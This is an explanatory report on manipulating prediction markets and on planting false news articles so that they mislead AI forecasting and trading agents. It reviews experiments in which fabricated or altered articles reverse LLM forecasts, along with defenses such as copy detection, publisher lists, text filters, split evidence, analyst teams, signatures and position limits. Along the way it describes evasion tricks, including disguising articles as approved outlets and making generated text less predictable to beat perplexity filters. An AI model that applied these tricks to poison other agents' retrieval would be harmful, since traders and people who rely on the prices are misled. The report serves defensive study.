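In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter had people trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. They told each half of the traders a different amount that it would not pay, so the traders could work out the payout together but not alone. In some sessions, they rewarded some traders for a higher price. These traders bid more, but the others compensated by changing the prices at which they would trade, and prices were as accurate as in sessions without manipulators.

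Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that manipulators can even improve prices. They adapted a model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which one trader knows what an asset is worth, others trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sees only their combined orders. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, the informed trader expects a profit of

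½ × σ_v × σ_u,

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value (a measure of how much it varies) and σ_u is the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. The uninformed traders pay for this profit. If their orders vary twice as much, the informed trader earns twice as much, because it is harder for the market maker to tell which orders reflect real knowledge.

Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator to a market model, who wants the price to be close to a target. Other traders know the average target and allow for it, so that average has no effect on the price. But they don't know the exact target, so the manipulator's orders have the same effect as extra orders from uninformed traders. This makes it more profitable to be informed, so more traders pay for research, and prices can become more accurate on average.

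Hanson explains the idea without the mathematics in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that a particular purchase can still raise the price, but claims that prices are more accurate on average when traders know that manipulators may be present. He acknowledges that the theory rests on assumptions and that the data don't cover every situation.

Real election markets have also recovered from large, suspicious trades. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied a contract on President Bush's re-election on the TradeSports exchange. On 15 October 2004, one trader's sales cut its price from 54 to 10 points out of 100 in three minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. A trader who had immediately bought the contracts back would have lost more than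 10% of the investment. A month earlier, the price had taken about 45 minutes to recover from a 13-point drop.

Rhode and Strumpf also studied election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party officials bet openly and newspapers sometimes accused them of rigging the odds. In presidential races, the odds generally returned to their earlier range within days of an alleged manipulation. When they included races for governor and mayor, prices were still above that range five days after alleged Democratic manipulation, which suggests that the smaller markets recovered more slowly. They could not establish whether the accusations were true.

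Their experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets avoids that problem. In 2000, one of them made 11 sets of trades on the presidential election, using a digit of the Dow Jones stock index to choose the side so that the trades carried no information. The trades moved prices by about 4% on average. Half the effect was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve. But when the researcher traded in two related markets at once, as someone with inside information probably would, the effect lasted about a day.

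### Errors that lasted for months

A much larger experiment produced the opposite result. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, traded in 817 markets on Manifold, a site with its own currency that users could convert into donations to charity. They randomly chose whether to raise a market's price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank from 10 points to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. More than half the effect remained after two months, even though automated traders looking for mispriced contracts did much of the trading on the site.

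In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, price errors can persist for two reasons. First, traders who dislike risk stop betting before they have fully corrected the price. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, they reversed only about 40% of the price change. Second, traders learn from the price itself. If they give it a weight of λ and their own opinion a weight of 1 − λ, a larger λ makes the error last longer, and when λ is 1, nobody corrects it.

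The experimental results fit this model. Markets with an above-median number of traders recovered 33% of the change within a week, compared with 17% for the others. Markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, where traders could find a separate estimate, recovered 47%, compared with 23% for the others. Both differences are only weakly significant.

Manifold traders had very little incentive to correct prices, however. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where a 5-point change would have cost them more than 200 units of the site's currency, then worth $2 in donations. In a market priced near 50%, undoing such a change would have earned a trader about ten cents on average, and few people would research a question for that amount. At TradeSports, traders had bet more than $15 million on the 2004 presidential race. A sudden 44-point fall without any news is also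 much more obviously wrong than a 5-point change.

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a second experiment in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. Prices again recovered only partly in the first week. They seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but the sample is too small to be sure. Rasooly and Rozzi's trades cost an average of $15.72, so the reward for correcting the price was still well under a dollar in a typical market.

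Larger markets might not be safer. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price change of a given size to last longer in a very large market, because it costs more to reverse and because a large purchase looks more like it came from someone who knows something. They haven't tested this, and among the markets they studied, the busier ones recovered faster. Together, the two studies suggest that traders quickly correct obvious errors in closely watched markets but may leave small, believable errors in quiet ones for months. The plant contract would probably trade in a quiet market.

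### When the false report reaches the correctors

These studies all examine manipulation through trading. Rhode and Strumpf left out false information because the law already banned it. Rasooly and Rozzi left "manipulation through buzz", such as posting comments to influence other traders, to future research. The studies therefore don't show how quickly a market would recover from a false article.

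Rhode and Strumpf point out that a manipulator usually can't succeed without changing other traders' beliefs. A manipulator who only trades can do this only indirectly, by making purchases that look informed. Someone who publishes a false article changes beliefs directly, including those of AI trading agents that would otherwise have bet against the wrong price.

In the 2006 experiment, the researchers gave the traders only true clues. A false-evidence attack is more like giving many of them the same false clue, which they believe and trade on. Hanson and Oprea's model doesn't cover this kind of attack either, because its manipulator can add orders but can't change what the informed traders know.

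A shared false clue is especially harmful because averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose *n* agents each make an independent error with standard deviation σ, and a false article adds a common error with standard deviation τ. The standard deviation of their average error is

√(σ²/*n* + τ²).

If 100 agents make independent errors of 20 percentage points, their average is typically off by only 2 points. If they also share an error of 20 points, the average is typically off by about 20, however many agents take part.

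A defender of self-correction can reply that deceived agents, like other uninformed traders, lose money to anyone who checks the facts, so more deceived agents means a greater reward for checking. This argument works as long as some traders can learn the truth. Human traders could phone the regulator, employees of the plant's owner may know that no decision has been made, and the regulator could publish a denial. Official denials ended the White House and Walmart hoaxes within an hour.

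But a denial isn't guaranteed. The fake Los Angeles poll lasted several days, until its author admitted it was fake. A regulator might not notice an article on an obscure site, or might decline to comment on a pending decision. The regulator's staff know the truth, but the law or their employer may forbid them to trade on it.

Even an insider who can trade may struggle to convince other traders. A reader of Hanson's post asked how an insider could prove they weren't a manipulator posing as an insider. Someone who sells the plant contract at 60 cents because they know no approval has come has the same problem. Other traders see only the sale, and the article gives them a reason to think the seller is wrong.

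Agents that never saw the article may not do much to correct the price either. The agent in the earlier example gives two thirds of the weight to the market price (λ = 2/3 in Rasooly and Rozzi's model). If its own forecast is still 30% when the contract trades at 60 cents, its blended forecast is 50%. It trades only when the blended forecast is at least 10 cents from the price, so it would sell at 60 cents but stop as soon as the price fell. Giving more weight to the price makes an agent harder to deceive with a false article, but also less likely to correct an error that other agents have caused.

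### The cost of correcting the plant contract

Suppose a trader knows that the article is false and that the chance of approval is still 30%. In the thin market described earlier, with *b* at 1,000, the trader can buy contracts that pay $1 if no approval comes. Bringing the approval price from 60 cents back to 30 costs

1,000 × ln(0.60/0.30) = $693.

This buys about 1,253 contracts, worth an average of 70 cents each, or $877 in total. The trader therefore makes an average profit of $184 before fees, about 27% of the money spent.

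That is an attractive return for a few weeks, but a risky one. The trader loses the whole $693 if the regulator approves the plant, which happens 30% of the time, and gains $560 otherwise. Selling early would be difficult because a large sale would push the approval price up again.

A trader with limited money would therefore stop before fully correcting the price. Someone with $1,000 who followed the Kelly criterion and allowed for the effect of their own buying would spend about $296 and leave the price near 45 cents. Someone with $4,500 would stop when the price reached about 35 cents. Several traders could together correct the price fully if each knew the article was false.

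The cost of correcting the price grows if deceived agents keep buying. Each time new agents found the article and spent $560 to lift the price from 30 back to 60 cents, the trader would need another $693 to correct it. Each round would add $184 to the average profit, but every bet would depend on the same decision by the regulator. After three rounds, the trader would have $2,079 at stake and a 30% chance of losing all of it. A wealthy trader might welcome the extra buyers, in line with Hanson's argument, but a trader with only $2,000 would run out of money during the third round.

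A trader who can't check the article has much less reason to sell. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a careful reader would raise the forecast to 63% if manipulators targeted 2% of cases, and so would have no reason to sell at 60 cents. If manipulators targeted 10% of cases, the reader would forecast 44%, spend up to $310 pushing the price down to 44 cents, and expect to earn only about $52. Even traders who reason well can therefore leave a false price in place.

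The profit from correcting a price also limits how much traders will pay to investigate a story. In the thin market, a trader who spent more than $184 checking the story would lose money on average. In a market as deep as the one on JD Vance, the same correction would require about $475,000 and earn $126,000 on average, enough to hire a lawyer or researcher to find out what the regulator had decided. The prices that are cheapest to move with false news are therefore also the least profitable to investigate and correct.

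### Prices that people have already used

A correction can come too late even if it takes only minutes. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the sudden fall in Bush's price in October 2004. The trader behind it had invested about $20,000, while a full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf conclude that the attack succeeded if the trader wanted publicity.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked outside observers to forecast an asset's value using only its market price. Seeing the price made the forecasts significantly more accurate. When the researchers gave some traders a stake in what the observers forecast, those traders tried to manipulate the price.

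Fear of manipulation can also do harm. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes another experiment, in which managers could base their decisions on market prices. When manipulators were present, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. Suspicion led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market. If false news became common, a company or a government might ignore accurate prices as well as false ones.

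### Whether deceived agents lose money

Another part of the self-correction argument is that deceived traders lose money and influence over time. Whether they do depends on how often the false news happens to indicate the correct direction for the price.

Zhang and Stadie found little change in average accuracy on stock questions because about half of their false articles favored the direction in which the price later moved. Of the 183 articles, 96 (52%) did so, and the forecasts made with the false articles were right just as often. The average error of the forecasts grew by only 0.27 percentage points.

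The same thing happened with 37 stocks from ForecastBench. Overall accuracy was 55% without the false articles and 56% with them, but accuracy fell from 51% to 27% when the false article pointed the wrong way and rose from 59% to 88% when it pointed the right way. Results like these would give an owner no reason to turn the agent off or give it less money.

Prediction-market questions are different because most of the events people ask about don't happen. Lu and Zhang measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities (lower is better). Their most accurate program had instructions to consider base rates, meaning how often similar events happen. It scored 0.184 with no false articles, 0.432 with five that favored "yes", and 0.177 with five that favored "no", which was slightly better than without an attack.

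Only 15% of the events in the test happened, but the program's clean forecasts averaged 39%. Articles favoring "yes" pushed forecasts that were already too high even further from the truth, while articles favoring "no" usually pushed them closer to it. A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a forecaster gives every question the same probability *f*, and a share *r* of the events happen, the Brier score is

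(*f* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The table uses the average forecast under each condition as *f*, with *r* at 0.15.

| False articles | Average forecast | Score from the formula | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| Five favoring "yes" | 68% | 0.408 | 0.432 |
| Five favoring "no" | 31% | 0.154 | 0.177 |

The formula comes close to the measured scores even though it ignores all differences between questions, so the base rate explains most of the difference between the two attacks. Relying on the articles favoring "no" was just as much a mistake, but it didn't worsen the program's score because those articles usually supported the right answer.

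The claim that deceived traders lose money is therefore most convincing when the attacker makes an unlikely event look more likely, as in the plant example, where the agents lost more than a third of their money on average. An attacker who makes an unlikely event look even less likely is harder to detect, because agents that believe the report will bet against the event and usually win, even if they pay slightly too much for each contract.

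An agent's owner can take a long time to notice even large average losses. If the agent repeatedly paid 47 cents for contracts that paid out 30% of the time, the owner would need roughly 35 settled bets to tell the losses from bad luck. If only one bet in ten relied on false news and the rest were fairly priced, the owner would need about 3,500.

Losses may not reduce the total money that deceived agents control, because owners can add more money and new customers can connect similar agents. Most traders on prediction markets lose money, according to the Bloomberg analysis, yet trading has kept growing.

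## Source diversity, filtering and proof of origin

It can take thousands of trades before an agent's losses show that it has been trading on false news, so its owner has to check what the agent reads before it trades. Newspapers have long told reporters to find a second source before printing a surprising claim. An agent can follow the same rule only if it can tell whether a second report comes from an independent source or copies the first.

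### What a second report is worth

Sources are independent when their reports do not derive from one another or from a common origin. Suppose a report of the plant's approval is five times as likely to appear if approval is really coming than if it isn't, and the forecast starts at 30%, or odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. By Bayes' rule, one report multiplies the odds by 5 and raises the forecast to 68%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and raise it to 98%. But if two outlets simply reprinted the first report, and would have done so whether or not it was true, their copies multiply the odds by 1 and the forecast stays at 68%.

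Partial copying also makes a second report much weaker evidence. Suppose a second outlet has a one-in-five chance of reprinting whatever the first publishes, and otherwise investigates for itself. When it investigates, it publishes the story 50% of the time if approval is coming and 10% of the time if it isn't. Once the first report is out, the second appears with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 if approval is coming and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if it isn't. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 2.1, instead of the 5 it would be if the outlet never copied, and the two reports together justify a forecast of 82% instead of 91%.

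### How models count copies

Copying is normal in the news business. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-identical article at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 28% of the archive and left out many copies' partners. In the 150 matched pairs the paper labeled, the most common links were news-agency stories (52 pairs) and articles shared between papers with the same owner (40).

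The team then made up false claims about invented people and asked four models whether each was true. When given no report, the models accepted almost none. The table shows the share they accepted after reading reports from invented outlets.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
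| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated reprints as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that carried the note, including the true ones, when it should have treated three copies like one report. These models are older than the ones behind current trading agents, and real articles contain much more than a single claim. The results still suggest that software should remove copies before the model reads them, because telling the model about them is unreliable.

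Metales and colleagues built software that groups copies of an article together and shows the model only the earliest. Comparing the wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had reworded, so they added a test that compares names, dates, numbers and quotations. An independent reporter usually finds a new witness or figure, so the test treats an article as a copy if less than 40% of these details are new. It caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports.

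On real articles with inserted claims, using both tests cut the share of false claims spread by rewrites that phi4 accepted from 67% to 14%. When the rewrites included invented details, it accepted 34%. With the tests, phi4 also accepted fewer true claims, but only by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer, because repetition had also made it accept more true claims.

The software recognized only 17% of the articles that journalists had reworked from a shared source, such as a press release, because journalists add their own details. It also gave almost no protection against two publishers who coordinated a lie without copying each other. phi4 accepted 62% of those lies without the software and 61% with it.

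A simple rule that requires two sources is weaker still, because one missed copy counts as a second source. If the software catches each copy 92% of the time, the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

Another approach is to trace where each article got its information. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a model to group the sources behind an answer by "evidence root", the original source of their support for the claim. An answer passes only if its sources have at least two roots. The news reports about Walmart and Litecoin would have failed, because they all came from one press release. But the model can only trace origins that articles disclose, and a fabricated article can cite a false one.

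In the earlier plant example, with manipulators targeting 2% of cases, a day without confirmation lowered the forecast from 63% to 38%. Under the same assumptions, confirmation by another outlet raises it from 63% to 92%, but only to 67% if manipulators always publish a second article that passes as independent.

### Lists of approved publishers

An operator can accept articles only from approved publishers, without judging the articles themselves. Lu and Zhang limited their program to the 2,000 most frequent of the 10,600 publishers in its archive. When nobody attacked it, the program was as accurate with this list as without it. When five false articles per question carried the names of obscure sites, 14% of eligible forecasts flipped, about the rate expected by chance. But when the same articles carried the names of approved outlets, 77% flipped, about the same as with no list.

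The list failed because it relied on a label that anyone could write. An agent that downloads a page directly from a newspaper's website can check the address, but one that buys search results depends on the search company to report the publisher correctly. Attribution can go wrong on a real platform, as it did when Polymarket timelines disguised links to a pro-Russian network as Reuters stories. Ordinary software also has to do the check, since models largely ignore the publisher's name.

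A story can be false even when its source is correctly labeled. Zhang and Stadie point out that an attacker can publish through paid press-release wires that a list of approved sources would admit. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, says the general weakness of these lists is that they judge the credibility of content by who published it. Someone who edits a page on a respected site therefore benefits from the site's reputation.

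Blocking sites that accept text from the public would prevent some of this. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such platforms for one research agent on 176 questions. The agent did not search more to compensate, and it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages, down from 12.5. A model's rating of the agent's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers warn that such ratings mostly reflect how well a report is written and may not capture the loss of first-hand experience.

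Both kinds of list would probably hurt a trading agent more than these tests suggest. Companies and officials often announce news on social media first, and a small trade site may be the only outlet covering the plant. A list based on how much a publisher produces also favors content farms.

### Filters that judge the text

A filter is meant to detect false articles regardless of who published them. Zhang and Stadie had the forecasting model check each retrieved passage separately for fabrication, then forecast from the passages that passed. This cut the reversal rate on stock questions from 74% to 23%, close to the rate at which such forecasts reverse by chance.

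The filter removed 99.7% of the false articles, but it also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine recent articles that the researchers added for comparison. The earlier verification test showed that models can't distinguish new events from invented ones, so the filter works largely by rejecting surprising news. An agent using it would be unlikely to be misled by the false article about the plant, but it might well miss a true report of the approval too.

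On days without an attack, the filter changed 27% of the system's decisions, compared with 18% when Zhang and Stadie reran the system without the filter. The filter also made forecasts much more cautious. Only 37% of the forecasts large enough to act on stayed large enough and kept the same direction. For a trader, the missed trades are a more obvious drawback than any loss of accuracy. Zhang and Stadie measured no such loss, but their sample was too small to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

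The filter was much less effective against genuine articles in which someone had altered one fact. It removed only 35% of these, and the reversal rate was 32% with or without the filter. The filter seems to rely mainly on how an article reads, and nearly all of an altered article is real journalism. Altering one fact is a somewhat less powerful attack than inventing a whole article.

Filters that need less computation look for statistical signs of machine-written text. One measure is perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns higher probability to each successive word. Models tend to write predictable text, so Lu and Zhang removed articles with unusually low perplexity. A threshold that discarded 5% of genuine articles initially caught every false one. When the researchers made the generated text slightly less predictable, most of the false articles got through and 67% of eligible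 forecasts flipped.

Zhang and colleagues found that perplexity barely separated planted text from real forum posts. The planted text was slightly more fluent, so a filter designed to remove garbled attacks would have removed real posts first. They estimated that having a model screen every retrieved page would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls.

### Dividing the evidence

A system can limit how much any one article affects its forecast, without having to identify which article is false. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea for programs that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its method, RobustRAG, divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers so that a few bad ones can't control the result. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG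 answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of passages, a guarantee the ordinary system lacked.

The simplest way to combine several probability forecasts is to take the median. The table shows a hypothetical system that forecasts the plant's approval eight times, each time from different documents. A run that reads a false article forecasts 95%. The example is the worst case, in which the false articles reach the runs that would otherwise have given the lowest forecasts.

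| Runs that read a false article | The eight forecasts (%) | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24, 26, 28, 29, 31, 32, 34, 36 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 26, 28, 29, 31, 32, 34, 36, 95 | 31.5% | 39% |
| 3 | 29, 31, 32, 34, 36, 95, 95, 95 | 35% | 56% |
| 4 | 31, 32, 34, 36, 95, 95, 95, 95 | 65.5% | 64% |
| 5 | 32, 34, 36, 95, 95, 95, 95, 95 | 95% | 72% |

The median hardly changes while false articles reach fewer than half of the runs, but beyond that point it fails completely. Xiang and colleagues say their method has the same limit and can work only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. Even a person would get the wrong answer if they had only these passages to read and most were false.

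Zhang and Stadie split their news archive into eight parts, let each run search only one part, and reported the median. The reversal rate was 82% when a false article reached all eight runs and 14% when it reached only one. Lu and Zhang made a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any article. With one false article per question, 18% of eligible forecasts flipped, compared with 56% for the ordinary program. With five, 52% flipped, because most of the roughly seven forecasts were then based on false articles. Their program also became more accurate on ordinary questions, because reading articles one at a time reduced its upward bias.

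Splitting the archive also weakens the system's response to true scoops. A scoop that appears in one article reaches only one run, just as a false article does, so the median limits its influence too. Zhang and Stadie found that splitting reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third. With no attack, splitting changed 21% of decisions, while rerunning the undivided system changed 9%.

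Filtering and splitting have different weaknesses, so the researchers also combined them by having each of the eight runs filter its own passages. The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that reversed. About 9% reversed by chance even with no false article.

| False articles in the archive | Splitting alone | Splitting and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| One invented article | 15.4% | 10.6% |
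| Four invented articles on one event, from different angles | 38.5% | 10.6% |
| Four versions of a genuine article with one altered fact | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| Eight versions | 18.5% | 14.3% |
| Sixteen versions | 25.9% | 17.9% |

The combination worked well against four altered articles and less well against sixteen, although the result for sixteen comes from only 42 questions and is imprecise. The filter let about half of the altered articles through, and when the archive contained sixteen, they often reached most of the runs.

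Using both defenses changed 29% of decisions on days without an attack. The defenses discarded 39% of the genuine passages and raised the share of forecasts too small to act on from 62% to 76%. Each forecast needed 48 model calls, compared with one for a simple system. A bank might accept that, but an agent competing to trade on fresh news would act more slowly and miss opportunities.

Splitting also requires control of the archive, so a firm that stores its own licensed news can divide it into eight parts, but an agent that uses a commercial search engine can't divide the web. The AIA Forecaster and xAI's system search the open web, so both systems could use only the filter among the defenses Zhang and Stadie tested.

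### Isolating sources on the open web

*ReliabilityRAG*, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), is the closest published method for web search. It works on whatever documents the search engine returns, so the operator doesn't need to control the archive. The model answers the question from each document separately. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents, on the assumption that attackers find it harder to get their documents to the top of the search results.

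Shen and colleagues proved that if the second model judged contradictions perfectly, the method would keep exactly the genuine documents whenever they outnumbered the malicious ones. If the model makes some errors, their proof requires that at most a fifth of the documents be malicious. The chance of failure then shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows.

These assumptions fit settled facts better than fresh news. Suppose four articles from last week say that the regulator has not decided whether to approve the plant, and one from this morning says it has approved it. The method would discard this morning's article, whether it was true or false. Relying on search rank is also doubtful for obscure contracts, since false articles written for a specific question ranked highly in Lu and Zhang's archive. A commercial search engine would also consider a site's reputation, which might lower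 such an article's rank.

*ReliabilityRAG* counts each document as a separate source, so one person with several websites counts as several sources. An obvious improvement would be to group documents by origin and run one forecast per group. Zhang and Stadie list this kind of source isolation among the defenses they did not test, and suggest giving less weight to sources with weak provenance or pages that only recently appeared in the search index. They also propose grouping near-identical articles and requiring several independent sources, but note that nobody has measured how much genuine news this would discard. Metales and colleagues offer a way to do the grouping, though they tested it on judging claims, not forecasting. For the plant, there might be only two or three genuine groups, so a few coordinated false ones could still form a majority.

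### Teams of agents

Some developers divide a trading system's work among several agents, hoping that one will catch another's mistake. Wang and Saxena compared three of these multi-agent arrangements against a single agent, using five types of false information on eight stocks.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 28% |
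| Three analysts reporting to an aggregator, then trader | 9% |
| Three analysts who debate for two rounds, then trader | 74% |

When an aggregator combined the analysts' views, it compared the false claim with their other findings and passed a hedged summary to the trader, which usually declined to act on it. When the analysts debated instead, they repeated the claim to one another until it looked like a consensus, and the trader acted on it. Reports of invented events changed every decision in the debate, but only 12% of decisions with an aggregator.

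The three analysts looked at company fundamentals, price indicators and market mood, but Wang and Saxena acknowledge that they all read the same feed, so they were not independent sources. The false story appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run. The protection probably came from comparing the story with prices and indicators, which the story's author had not changed. No similar data exists for the plant, so three analysts reading one false article about the regulator would share its error.

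The 9% figure also doesn't measure how often the team would miss real news, which is the main drawback. On ordinary news, the team with an aggregator made the same decision as the single agent for all eight stocks, but the single agent wanted to trade only one of them. This doesn't show whether the team would act on a true report that a chief executive had been arrested. A team that hedged on every dramatic story would score just as well in this test.

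In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate feeds limit the damage from poisoned data. They gave one analyst agent social media posts, another news and a third company fundamentals, and a coordinator combined their views. They then put false bad news about Apple in 15% to 75% of the social posts. The coordinator's forecasts shifted about half as far as the social analyst's, so the other two feeds weakened the attack without stopping it. With 75% false posts, the month's return fell by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for a single agent that read all three feeds and 1.4 for a version with two coordinators. The experiment covered one stock for one month and used a small model from 2024, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

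The attack also reached only one of the three feeds. The false tariff headline of 2025 appeared on X, on CNBC and at Reuters, so a social media analyst and a news analyst with separate feeds would both have read it. Adding agents also gives attackers more places to interfere. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* tested attacks on the analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager agents separately, and found serious weaknesses in all four roles.

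### Signatures, official filings and content credentials

Provenance is checkable evidence of who published an item and whether anyone altered it. For text, this can be a digital signature, a code that the publisher computes from the article using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code fits the article, and changing a single character breaks the match. An outsider who can fake a publisher's name in a search result still can't forge the signature without the secret key. Content credentials use the same technique to attach a record to a photo, video or document, showing who made it and how it was edited. An agent benefits only if its search tool passes along the signature or record with the content.

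Signatures would have exposed only some of the false reports described earlier. The hackers who took over the Associated Press's Twitter account could not have signed their post if the agency had kept its signing key separate from the account. But GlobeNewswire could have validly signed the false Litecoin announcement, because it did distribute the release. An agent would have needed to look for Walmart's signature, since the claim was about Walmart's decision. The misunderstood tariff interview was real, and a signed recording would not have stopped anyone from misreporting it.

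The false offer for Avon is the hardest case because it was itself an EDGAR filing. Wang and Saxena propose that agents act only on claims signed by the company concerned, and they give an EDGAR filing number as an example of such proof. But they acknowledge that "a signature binds origin, not truth". A company can also lie in an announcement it signs, although having its name on the lie would make it much easier to prosecute than an anonymous website.

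For the plant contract, the strongest proof would be a decision signed by the regulator. But that decision is also the settlement source, so by the time an agent had verified it, the contract would trade close to $1 and leave almost no profit. Genuine leaks are unsigned too, so an agent that waited for a signature would act late on true news. Wang and Saxena consider this delay the main drawback of requiring proof of origin, and add that nobody yet has the infrastructure it needs.

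In the earlier Bayes' rule example, an agent that waits gives up expected profit. If manipulators target 2% of cases, a report justifies a forecast of 63%, so an agent that buys at 30 cents expects to gain 33 cents per contract. If they target 10%, the forecast falls to 44% and the expected gain to 14 cents. An agent that ignores unsigned reports gives up all of this profit. Planted articles reduce the average gain, but buying on them at 30 cents loses nothing on average, because 30 cents was a fair price before they appeared.

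The losses begin once other deceived buyers have raised the price. At a price of 60 cents, an agent that acts on the report still gains an average of 3 cents if manipulators target 2% of cases, but loses an average of 16 cents if they target 10%. An unsigned report is therefore most dangerous to agents that read it after the price has moved.

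## Position limits, trading pauses and human review

An agent can limit how much it bets on the report about the plant even if it can't tell whether the report is true. Exchanges can slow trading while someone checks it, and people who use the price can wait before relying on it. These measures limit the damage, although the false article stays online and the model is still deceived.

### Limits on an agent's orders

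Wang and Saxena propose that an agent require stronger evidence for larger orders, so that no single unconfirmed report can change its portfolio by more than a set fraction. With a 5% limit, the agent in their simulation would have placed orders worth $1,000 after each favorable false item, instead of about $16,000. If 1,000 such agents read the same post, their orders would total $1 million instead of about $16 million.

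The table applies the idea to the plant contract in the thin market, where it takes $486 to lift the price from 35 to 60 cents. Each deceived agent has $1,000 and, without a limit, would spend $150. The gains are based on manipulators targeting 2% of cases, a rate at which the report justifies a forecast of 63%, and the losses are based on a rate of 10%, at which it justifies only 44%.

| Limit per unconfirmed report | Largest order | Deceived agents needed | Average gain from buying at 30 cents | Average loss from buying at 60 cents |
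|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 | 4 | $165 | $40 |
| 5% of capital | $50 | 10 | $55 | $13 |
| 1% of capital | $10 | 49 | $11 | $3 |

A position limit reduces gains and losses in the same proportion, so it can't turn a bad bet into a good one. But it keeps one mistake from ruining the agent's owner, and it forces the attacker to deceive more agents. The owner pays for this protection in missed profits, while other traders and people who rely on the price get much of the benefit. Owners therefore have a reason to set their limits higher than would be best for the market.

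The limit has to cover all unconfirmed reports about a contract together, or each new article would permit another order. It should also be enforced by ordinary code. Wang and Saxena again advise enforcing loss limits outside the model, because the model might override them if the reports it reads indicate that the regulator is about to announce an approval. Coinbase's clients can set trading limits of this kind.

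An owner could also set limits that rise as a report is confirmed. The agent might spend up to 1% of its capital on a single report, up to 5% once an independent source confirms it, and more only after the regulator has made a statement. This lets the agent profit a little from early news, but it depends on recognizing independent sources, which is difficult for the reasons given in the previous section.

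### Smaller orders when the agent is unsure

Wang and Saxena also suggest that doubt about a claim should carry through to the size of the order. The Kelly criterion shows how this could work. Suppose the contract trades at 30 cents, and the agent puts the chance of approval at 95% if the report is genuine and 30% if it is fabricated. If *q* is the probability that the report is genuine, the agent's forecast is 0.30 + 0.65*q*, and the fraction of its capital to spend is

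(0.30 + 0.65*q* − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.93*q*.

The size of the agent's order is proportional to *q*, the probability it assigns to the report being genuine. The agent would spend 93% of its capital if it were certain, 46% at *q* = 0.5 and 9% at *q* = 0.1.

Estimating *q* is difficult. Disagreement between an agent's runs is a poor guide, because runs that all read the same false article may agree closely. Nor can a developer rely on the models to make smaller forecasts when reports conflict, since their forecasts grew larger when they read two false reports that pointed in opposite directions. A developer could add a rule that cuts the order whenever the AIA Forecaster's supervisor notes weak sourcing. The rule would miss most attacks, because the supervisor noted weak sourcing in only 29% of Zhang and Stadie's attacked runs. Nobody has reported how often it raises the same concern about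 true news.

Requiring a larger predicted price move before trading is simpler, but it does not seem to help much. Zhang and Stadie repeated the analyses that depended on such a threshold at half and twice its original value and reached the same conclusions.

### What researchers have tested

Wang and Saxena proposed five defenses but tested only the team of analysts with an aggregator. They did not test order limits, evidence requirements or orders that shrink as doubt increases. They describe an example defense that scores each claim from 0 to 1, using the agent's market indicators, a table of company names and agreement between sources, and limits the change in position according to the score, but they give no results for it.

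The cautious trading setting is the closest thing to a tested limit. It stopped false news from prompting new trades, but false news could still lead an agent to cancel a planned purchase. An order limit has the same weakness because it can't make an agent go through with a purchase.

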